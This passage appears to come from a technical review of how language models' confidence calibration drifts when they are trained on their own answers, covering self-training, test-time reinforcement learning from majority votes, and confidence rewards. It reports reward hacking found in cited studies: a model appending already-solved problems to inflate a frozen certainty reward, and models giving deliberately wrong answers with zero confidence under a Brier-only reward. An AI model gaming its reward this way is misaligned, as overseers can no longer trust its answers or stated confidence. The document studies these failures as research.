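When p = 0.8, the logit rises by 0.2η four times out of five and falls by 0.8η the rest of the time, so its average change is zero.

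The result holds for any number of answers and any network. Training on a sampled answer y moves the parameters along ∇log p(y), the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. Averaged over exact samples from the model, this direction is

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, conclude from this that self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model, so any steady sharpening must come from some departure from exact sampling and single updates.

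The argument covers only the average step, but random variation around that average can also ruin calibration. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyses a model with one parameter, its probability of answering yes. In each round the model generates n answers, and the share of yes answers becomes the new probability. The average probability across runs stays the same, but every run ends at 0 or 1, because once all n answers agree, the model can't produce the other answer again.

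Suppose such a model starts with a confidence of 0.7 on many questions and its top answer is right on 70% of them. It will settle on that answer for 70% of the questions, whether or not the answer is true. The model ends up certain of all its answers but right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Reaching that point would take thousands of rounds with thousands of samples per question, but a single round with one sample. Fine-tuning changes a model much less per sample than refitting it from scratch, so five rounds may show little of this effect.

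In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that this sort of noise lowers a model's entropy on average, though single updates may raise it. Their proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters over the range of each update, which is true in the two-answer model only while confidence is below about 0.82. Above that, small random steps raise the average entropy slightly. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which way a mostly confident model will drift.

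### Five rounds on the same questions

Sumit and colleagues ran the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, and they fine-tuned it on all its answers, right or wrong. The updated model then answered the same questions, and the cycle continued for five rounds. In each round, they trained a small set of added weights on two passes through the answers, then merged those weights into the model. They repeated the main comparisons with three random seeds.

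They tested every version on 600 multiple-choice questions that didn't overlap with the trivia, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters. Before any self-training, the model answered 57.3% of these questions correctly, but its average confidence was 96.3%. Its ECE was 0.391, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

Raw ECE is a poor guide to drift from a starting point like this. Confidence has little room to rise, so further sharpening hardly shows, while anything that makes the model less confident looks like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the original model first, fitting a temperature (about 10.5, which is extremely high) on half the test questions, and kept that temperature for all later versions. They measured calibration drift as average confidence minus accuracy on the other half at that temperature, then swapped the halves and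 averaged the results.

After five rounds, accuracy had fallen slightly, from 0.573 to 0.567, and so had AUROC, from 0.711 to 0.704. Confidence had drifted up by 0.049, but raw ECE had risen by only 0.015.

The ranking got worse at the top, among the confident answers that an automatic system would act on first. The overall AUROC doesn't show this. Among the fifth of questions with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800 (from 104 right answers out of 120 to 96). Average precision, a ranking measure that gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the fall was statistically clear in each seed.

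Sumit and colleagues designed the study to test whether calibration fails in an earlier round than accuracy. They wrote the test into their code before the main runs and required a change of at least 0.02. One seed of three supported the hypothesis, and the other two were undetermined because the change in raw calibration was too small. Accuracy did not degrade in any run. The experiment therefore shows that confidence can drift while accuracy holds, but it can't show that a calibration alarm would give early warning of falling accuracy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found some evidence for early warning in sequential fine-tuning, where coverage degraded several steps before accuracy.

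### Fitting answers twice and cutting off the tail

The standard loop departed from the zero-gradient conditions in two ways. One was top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens (words or word pieces) until their total probability reaches a limit, here 0.95. If a is the total probability of the kept tokens, the model samples a kept token k with probability p(k)/a. The average step on its logit is

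η × [p(k)/a − p(k)]

which is positive whenever the sampler cuts anything off. The logit of each discarded token falls by ηp(k). With probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, the sampler drops the third token, and the average steps are +0.033η, +0.007η and −0.040η.

When the top token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the sampler always picks it, and the text becomes a string of pseudo-labels. The top token reached this threshold at 73% of the steps in the original model and at 90% after five rounds. Truncation reinforces itself because a sharper model produces less varied text for the next round.

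The other departure was to fit each answer twice. By the second pass the model has already moved towards that answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. In the two-answer example with p = 0.8 and η = 1, the entropy starts at 0.500 and falls to an average of 0.495 after one pass on a sampled answer and 0.473 after a second pass on the same answer. The second drop is about four times the first, although with steps of this size there is no overall drop if the starting confidence is about 0.9. In a real network the effect also depends on how much fitting one answer changes the others.

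Sumit and colleagues measured the combined effect by the entropy kept per round, which is the factor by which the model's entropy on its own generated answers changes from one round to the next. They took the geometric average of this factor over four transitions. A value of 1 means no sharpening.

| Training loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | Calibration drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 3 | 0.795 | +0.049 |
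| Two passes, exact sampling | 1 | 0.856 | +0.026 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 0.881 | −0.003 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 3 | 0.944 | −0.017 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 | −0.073 |

Under the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Switching from two passes to one helped more than switching to exact sampling. Part of that gain came from training less, but the control with half the answers sharpened more than the single-pass loop despite taking the same number of training steps. With both changes in place, entropy was 0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. This last result comes from only one seed.

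Even in that run, the model didn't stay calibrated. Its entropy on trivia answers stayed flat, but its confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 0.073 lower than it should have been. The training objective concerns the probability of generated text, so the zero-gradient argument doesn't guarantee anything about confidence in another format.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found a similar neutral point in the older model GPT-2 after nine generations of training on its own output. Srivastava varied the temperature at which the model generated its training text and measured how evenly the resulting models used words. Entropy fell at temperatures below about 0.997 and rose above it, so exact sampling, at a temperature of 1, was close to neutral. But in texts of equal length, the models trained at 1 used 43% fewer distinct words than the original, though they used common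 words more evenly. Entropy can therefore stay steady while a model loses rare words, and perhaps rare answers.

### Remedies that hold confidence and remedies that overshoot

Several of the remedies that Sumit and colleagues tested come from work on model collapse, the loss of variety and quality over generations of training on generated text. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the collapse to overconfidence in generated text. Their truncated cross-entropy loss ignores every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and treats the rest normally. They report that models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. They evaluated the method with knowledge and language tests, which don't measure calibration.

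They also examined the focal loss, which shrinks the weight of confident tokens gradually:

L = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 2, a token at 0.5 gets a quarter of its usual weight and a token at 0.95 gets a four-hundredth.

The table shows results after five rounds, averaged over three seeds. The last two columns compare ECE at the original temperature with ECE after entropy matching, a label-free correction explained in the next subsection.

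| Method | AUROC | Drift | ECE, old temperature | ECE, entropy matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per round | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
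| 50% reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

A single pass, truncated cross-entropy, and an entropy bonus (which rewards spread-out predictions) all kept average confidence close to accuracy, but none clearly improved AUROC. A single pass preserved average precision, at 0.781, and takes less compute than the standard loop, so it is probably the best default of the three.

The focal loss and using two different samples both improved discrimination but left the model underconfident. The focal loss formula is partly responsible, because with γ = 2, an answer that is right 80% of the time has the lowest loss at a confidence of about 0.63. Two samples have a similar effect when they disagree, because the model has to divide its probability between them. Using four exact samples per question made the model even more underconfident in a single-seed run, with a drift of −0.129.

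The focal loss may have helped largely by training the model less, since its formula gives most tokens very little weight. Its AUROC was 0.022 higher than that of the control with half the answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds.

Replacing half the model's answers with the datasets' reference answers caused the largest overshoot into underconfidence. Measured from the calibrated start, average confidence ended 0.190 below accuracy. Mixing in real data is the standard defence against collapse, and it appeared to help when measured by raw ECE, which fell by 0.072. But a system with a fixed threshold would then pass people many cases that it could have handled alone. This problem is easy to overlook because the errors are on the cautious side.

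*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that when cross-entropy training converges, a model's average entropy on the training data equals its average training loss, which may explain the overshoot. At convergence, multiplying all the logits by a constant can't reduce the loss further. The average logit of the training answers must then equal the average logit under the model's own probabilities, which makes the loss and the entropy equal.

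Many reference answers are facts that a small model hasn't learned. Its loss on them stays high, so its entropy has to rise to match, and in the experiment entropy nearly tripled over four rounds. The equality between loss and entropy also fits the other results. Memorising one answer per question lowers both, whereas training on several different answers to the same question keeps both high. Sumit and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and two training passes may be too few for the equality to hold exactly.

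Selecting answers by confidence seems to worsen calibration drift. When Sumit and colleagues trained on the more confident half of each round's answers, the drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half with the same amount of training. This result comes from one seed and one selection rule, so it is weak evidence, but it agrees with the pseudo-label experiments, where a confidence threshold let confident mistakes through. Filtering of this kind provably prevents collapse in some settings, so a developer who uses it for that purpose may make calibration worse.

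### Entropy matching

Sumit and colleagues tried to correct the drift by choosing a new temperature after each round, without using labels. They first calculated the average entropy of the original model's predictions on the test questions, at its fitted temperature. After each round, they chose the temperature that gave the updated model the same average entropy on those questions. Raising the temperature always raises entropy, so at most one temperature gives a match.

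This can work because a temperature fitted on labels minimises cross-entropy, and at that temperature the model's average entropy equals its average loss on the labelled data. If an update changes neither the accuracy nor the ranking of the answers, the lowest loss that a temperature can achieve should stay about the same, and so should the entropy at the best temperature. The original entropy can then replace the labels when fitting a new temperature.

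Entropy matching, which uses no labels, gave results close to those of a temperature refitted on labels. It reduced the ECE of the focal-loss model from 0.147 to 0.094, and the refitted temperature reduced it to 0.091. The two ECEs were within 0.010 of each other for every method except label smoothing, which trains on softened targets. After entropy matching, the focal-loss model still had a higher AUROC than the standard one, 0.750 against 0.699. Training with a loss that improves the ranking and then setting a new temperature therefore gave better results than any single remedy.

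For the standard loop, however, no temperature helped much. ECE was 0.090 at the old temperature and 0.089 after refitting it on labels. The drift of +0.049 is real, but most of the remaining error had a shape that a single temperature couldn't correct. Recalibration helped mainly where a remedy had overcorrected.

Entropy matching also came close to the result obtained with labels in Qwen3-8B. Training on reference answers alone left ECE at 0.247 with the old temperature, and entropy matching reduced it to 0.057. Sumit and colleagues tested only the standard loop and reference answers at this size. The rest of the comparison is based on one model of 1.7 billion parameters and 600 multiple-choice questions. The effects were modest, and Sumit and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons. The ranking of remedies could easily change in a larger model or with open-ended answers.

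A more basic limit is that accuracy hardly changed, ending between 0.563 and 0.569 across the methods in the table. Developers normally update a model to make it better, and a model that becomes more accurate should usually become more confident. Entropy matching would hold its confidence down, and if accuracy fell instead, it would leave the model overconfident. The method can't detect either change in accuracy without labels, so developers should treat it as a stopgap between labelled checks.

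Sumit and colleagues adapted the method from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), which describes a version of this problem. Luo, Wang and colleagues wanted to calibrate chat models without labels by using the pre-trained models they were built from, because pre-trained models are usually better calibrated. But fitting the chat model's temperature to the pre-trained model's probabilities made the chat model underconfident. When the two models choose different answers, the pre-trained model gives the chat model's answer a low probability, which pushes the temperature up even if that answer is right.

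Their solution was to fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this reduced ECE on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with labels. The approach suits a learning system whose updates change some answers, if the developer keeps the older model available and can trust its calibration.

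### Answers written with the solution in view

Developers often improve a model's answers before training on them, which also breaks the zero-gradient condition. In self-distillation, they give one copy of the model extra information, such as a worked solution, and train a second copy to imitate it without that information. The solution makes the first copy assign much higher probability to some answers, so its confidence is higher than the second copy's information justifies.

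In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to mathematics problems. The model used these words about 182 times per response without help and about 9 times when it could see the full solution. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each type.

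Training on unaided responses lowered accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark only slightly, from 92.2% to 90.9%. Training on responses the model wrote after seeing the solution lowered it to 65.5%, even though all of those responses were correct. The contrast loosely fits the zero-gradient argument, since the unaided responses were close to ordinary samples, apart from being selected for correctness. It also shows that the training can harm accuracy as well as confidence, possibly because a model that learns to leave out expressions of doubt may also stop making the checks that accompany them.

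Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied the confidence that models state in words after this kind of training. On science questions, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and its accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. Because accuracy rose more than confidence, ECE fell from 0.587 to 0.486, even though the model came closer to claiming certainty every time. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons they report, although Zhang and colleagues describe the training as making overconfidence worse.

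The loss of discrimination is a stronger reason for concern. On tool-use tasks, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. With average confidence at 0.996, almost all answers tied, and a confidence threshold could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues corrected this by changing the confidence statement in the training text. The model attempts each question several times without the solution, and its success rate replaces the stated confidence. On the tool-use tasks, ECE fell from 0.321 to 0.228 and the ranking measure recovered to 0.555. When they trained the model on tool use and then on science, ECE on science was 0.126 with the correction and 0.513 with ordinary self-distillation. The main form of the method needs a reliable way to check the answers, so the improvement came from outside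 information rather than from the model's own judgement.

### Repeated self-revision

A system can also revise its answers repeatedly without changing its weights. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer MMLU questions, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. ECE tended to rise, and high-confidence answers became less accurate. Llama-2-7B's accuracy also tended to fall with more rounds, so rising confidence can't explain all of the increase in its ECE.

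Most of these experiments used only prompts. In one arm, the models were fine-tuned, but on another team's self-correction dataset rather than the answers from each round. Accuracy and ECE both improved for Llama-2-7B and got worse for the stronger reasoning model. The study therefore supports the claim that self-revision can inflate confidence, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning on a model's own answers.

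Huang and colleagues also compared calibrating once before the revisions, once after them, and after every round. In the abstract, they describe calibrating after every round as the most effective, but their results and conclusion support a single calibration at the end. The reported results are more reliable than the abstract, and they fit Sumit and colleagues' experiment, in which a correction fitted to the original model became outdated. For Llama-2-7B, calibrating before the revisions led to a higher ECE than not calibrating.

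Calibrating after every round did worse than calibrating once at the end. The reason is harder to see, since both methods finish with a fresh correction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the revisions between calibrations dilute the effect. Errors might also have accumulated in the predictions of the auxiliary network they used to set the temperature, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Higher confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

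To revise its own answers, a model must be able to judge them, and the chat format appears to distort that judgement. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

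Across six open models on MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 0.158 for the probability of the word "true", 0.181 for a percentage the model gave, and 0.268 for a phrase it chose, such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. Flattery of the user would produce the opposite bias.

The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The bias therefore concerns answers that the format attributes to the model, and can't come from private knowledge of how the model reached them. When the format attributed the options to the model, its confidences in the four options for the same question added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. When the options appeared in the user's message, the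 total was between 135% and 243%, still far above the correct 100%.

A developer can reduce the bias without retraining by moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. On the "true" measure, this lowered average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway to the 0.096 of base models, which have had no chat training. Moving the answer would be a sensible precaution in any loop where a model grades its own answers to choose which to train on, since inflated grades would let more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so how much the bias adds to drift over repeated updates remains unmeasured.

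## Reinforcement learning from a model's own votes and certainty

When a model trains equally on all its sampled answers, the updates from different answers cancel on average. Reinforcement learning breaks this balance by giving each answer a reward and making answers with above-average rewards more likely. If nobody has labelled the questions, the reward must come from the model itself, usually from agreement among its answers or from its certainty while writing them.

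### How majority rewards raise confidence

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) updates a language model on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. The model samples many answers to each question, often 32 or 64, and the training program treats the most common one as the correct label. It gives a reward of 1 to every sample that matches the label and 0 to the others, then updates the weights. The new version then answers the questions again. Papers on the method call the most common answer the "majority" even when it has less than half the votes.

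In the two-answer model with a single logit, if the majority answer has probability p, the average step raises its logit by ηp(1 − p), whether or not the answer is true. Many training programs divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, which makes the average step η√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.95, that is 0.22η, more than four times the step from an ordinary pseudo-label.

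He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which normally checks answers against known solutions.) Suppose each round maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model at the start of the round. The best possible update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The majority answer's probability changes from p to

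p′ = p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

which amounts to multiplying its odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(1/β).

Suppose β = 1 and the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, with a probability of 0.40, while the right answer has 0.35. Three ideal rounds raise the wrong answer to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93, and lower the right one to 0.04. A right answer that started at 0.40 would rise by the same amounts. So if the model was calibrated on questions where its most common answer started at 0.40, it is now 93% confident in answers that are right 40% of the time.

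Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so the model changes less each time. A penalty on the distance from the original model, rather than from the latest version, could also stop the rise. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would settle at 0.64. In practice the penalty is usually much too weak for this. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang et al., 2025) used a default β of 0.005, which would multiply the odds by exp(200) before the penalty balanced the reward.

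Sharpening can still raise accuracy, because it makes each single answer as good as the majority vote. Suppose three questions have two possible answers each, and the model gives the right one with probabilities 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. A single sample is right 53% of the time on average, while the majority vote is right on two of the three questions. If training makes every sample match the majority, single-sample accuracy rises to 67%, although the model has learned no new answers and can no longer get the third question right. Before training, its average confidence in its top answers was also 67%, matching their accuracy. Training raises that confidence to 100%, while the accuracy of those answers stays at 67%.

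### Accuracy rises, then collapses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. As training went on, agreement with the majority kept rising, while the accuracy of the rewards and the model's test accuracy both fell. The model therefore became increasingly overconfident, if agreement is taken as the measure of confidence.

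They then tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the divergence penalty and the number of samples for five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly all settings. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The starting model also affected the timing. A Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, whereas a Qwen model that had already been through further training kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the collapse step to choose which model to train, and describe this as a test that takes little compute and needs no labels. But they define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which is measured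 against the true answers, so an operator without labels would need a substitute.

In a separate test, the model was trained on 25 problems one at a time, for 100 passes each, with a reward for low entropy rather than agreement with a majority. Training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

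### Where voting works

In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. All three random seeds gave stable runs with 32 problems and collapse with 512. The model also diverged less from the original when trained on fewer problems, by 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Training directly on a 40-problem test set improved accuracy on that set and on another one.

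The gains didn't depend on having correct labels. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem and agreement was approaching 100%, yet accuracy on two other sets of problems had improved. This is worrying for calibration because the model had become almost certain of wrong answers on the problems it practiced on, and in test-time training those are the questions users want answered.

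*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports that training on majority votes raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points over the untrained models, across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper suggests that wrong labels often do limited harm because a model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has 20% of the samples, the right answer has 10%, and other wrong answers share the remaining 70%. That 70% gets a reward of 0, just as it would with the true label. If instead the most common answer is wrong and has 60%, and the right answer has 40%, every sample gets the wrong reward.

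Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that models trained on their own votes also improved on almost all the benchmarks they had not practised on. Early gains from voting are therefore real, so an operator who watches only accuracy has good reason to keep training.

A small dataset doesn't always prevent collapse, however. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting collapsed for two of five models on AIME 2025, which contains only 30 competition problems. Both models started with accuracies below 1%. He and colleagues' model probably tolerated wrong labels better because it started out stronger, though differences in the training set-up could also explain the contrast.

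### More votes cannot correct a wrong majority

Wang and colleagues split the error in a majority label into two parts, for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is correct. If the model could sample for ever, the majority would be right whenever ρ is above one half and wrong whenever it is below. Let B equal 1 if this long-run majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of m actual samples differs from the long-run majority. The probability that the label is wrong is then

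U = B + (1 − 2B)V

If the long-run majority is right, U equals V, and the label is wrong only through bad luck in sampling. If it is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and only bad luck can produce a correct label. Bad luck becomes rare quickly as the number of votes grows, because

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ = 0.7, the label is wrong at most 8.4% of the time when 31 samples vote and at most 0.65% when 63 do. With ρ = 0.3, a single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but the label is wrong at least 91.6% of the time with 31 samples and at least 99.3% with 63.

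A 70–30 split in the model's votes looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong, so any rule that uses only the votes must treat the two cases alike. A calibration set could show how often a 70% majority is right overall, but only for the version of the model that produced the votes.

In one of the failed AIME 2025 runs, the accuracy of the majority labels stayed close to zero from the start, while the average share of samples in the majority rose steadily towards one. Test accuracy eventually fell to zero, but the rising agreement would have looked like steady progress to anyone without the answers.

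Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates when the vote is close, because those labels are the most likely to change with another round of sampling. It matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It reduces the damage from sampling noise but not from confident wrong majorities. On AIME 2025, it collapsed for the same two models as ordinary voting did.

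### Right answers that die out

A right answer often stays common among a model's answers for a while before training removes it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training in three models. The models could already reliably solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before, and became less accurate on 21.6%.

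Most of this was not visible in the average. On MATH-500, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems. On the problems that ended badly, the right answer won about 58% of the votes held early in training and almost none in the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the right one rarely won again. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems, mainly because it was already right on most of them.

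Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning that needs no labels. It rises while answers compete and falls as the model settles on one, typically before test accuracy drops. Because it also falls when the model settles on the right answer, the flip rate is better at showing when an intervention might still help than whether one is needed.

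The method uses the flip rate to reduce rewards while the majority is unstable. It also gives minority answers a small reward if they have at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates on problems where one answer has become dominant after a period of competition. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with ordinary voting to 29.2% for the Llama model, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

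Du and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing vote with rewards that depend on each answer's share of the samples, adjusted for entropy. This raised one model's average accuracy from 41.5% to 44.2%. In the two-answer case, a reward equal to the answer's share alone gives an average step of ηp(1 − p)(2p − 1). At p = 0.6 this is a fifth of the step from a majority reward, so a narrow lead still grows, but more slowly. Du and colleagues also add a bonus for rare answers that the model produced with low entropy, which can counteract this growth.

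A correct minority could also win if the model were more confident in its correct answers. Mehrish and Vascon weight each sample by its confidence and by how similar its reasoning is to that of other samples with the same answer. Without confidence weights, 8 correct samples would need to be about 3.3 times as similar to one another as 24 wrong ones to overturn the vote. That requirement falls exponentially as the model's confidence in the correct samples rises relative to the wrong ones. The method improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. As they acknowledge, it can fail when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers, and repeated sharpening tends to produce that overconfidence.

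### Certainty as the reward

Some methods skip the vote and reward certainty directly, much as entropy minimisation does for classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty. For each token in an answer, it computes

−(1/N) Σ log(N × p(j))

where N is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p(j) is the probability of token j. The result is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. The reward is the average over the whole answer.

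Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three kinds of reward. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training on self-certainty worked nearly as well as training on true answers in mathematics, and much better in programming, which the model hadn't practised. The model trained on self-certainty was more confident overall, but its self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other model's did. A model can evidently get better at separating right answers from wrong ones while its confidence inflates, so recalibration is worth trying. Self-certainty isn't a probability, though,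 so recalibration would first require converting it into one using labelled examples.

The reward has to change along with the model. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model being trained began exploiting the reward after about 100 updates by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average certainty. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current model avoided this in their runs.

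Other certainty rewards fail in different ways. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting also degraded, but more slowly. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, an entropy reward collapsed in 11 of 30 runs and majority voting in 3.

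### What an outside verifier corrects

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. For some tasks, independent evidence is easy to get. A program can run code against tests or check a proof, and the result doesn't change when the model becomes more confident.

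Having the model check its own work falls somewhere in between. In a test by He and colleagues, a model did this on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The accuracy of the model's verdicts fell at around step 200, as it began to exploit its own checking, then recovered and stayed above 0.5. Its true success rate kept rising. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

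A reliable verifier can correct a wrong majority, but it doesn't by itself produce calibrated confidence. Suppose a group of questions looks alike to the model, and answer A is right on a share q of them and answer B on the rest. If the model samples A with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer, the average step on the logit is

η × p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

When q = 0.6, this is positive at every p, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. That is the most accurate policy, since it is right 60% of the time, while choosing A 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. But confidence read from the model's probabilities, or from agreement among its samples, will then be 100%. Ordinary training on true labels would have stopped at p = 0.6.

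*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency in language models. A small change to the reward removes it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a reward equal to the verdict, 1 or 0, minus the probability that the model gave to the answer it sampled. On average, this reward follows the gradient of the Brier score. In the two-answer case the step becomes

2η × p(1 − p)(q − p)

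which is zero at p = q. The training program needs to know only whether the chosen answer was right, so the method suits systems that never find out what would have happened if they had answered differently.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Language models that reason at length often state their confidence as a number at the end. A right-or-wrong reward ignores this number, so a model earns the same for a correct guess whether it states 50% or 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. If the model states confidence c, the reward is

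R = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². Its slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), so the best c is p. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20.

A model that states its confidence honestly receives an average reward of p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This requires the correctness term. With the Brier term alone, an honest model receives an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at p = 0.6, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

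Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. With the Brier term alone, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets. Doubling the Brier term while keeping the correctness reward caused a more selective failure, because a deliberate wrong answer then earns more reward whenever p is below one half. On a set of factual questions, accuracy fell proportionally more as difficulty increased, from 63% with a right-or-wrong reward to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. With the Brier term at its normal weight, accuracy was about the same as with a right-or-wrong reward.

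Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the paragraphs to create uncertainty. They tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
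| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
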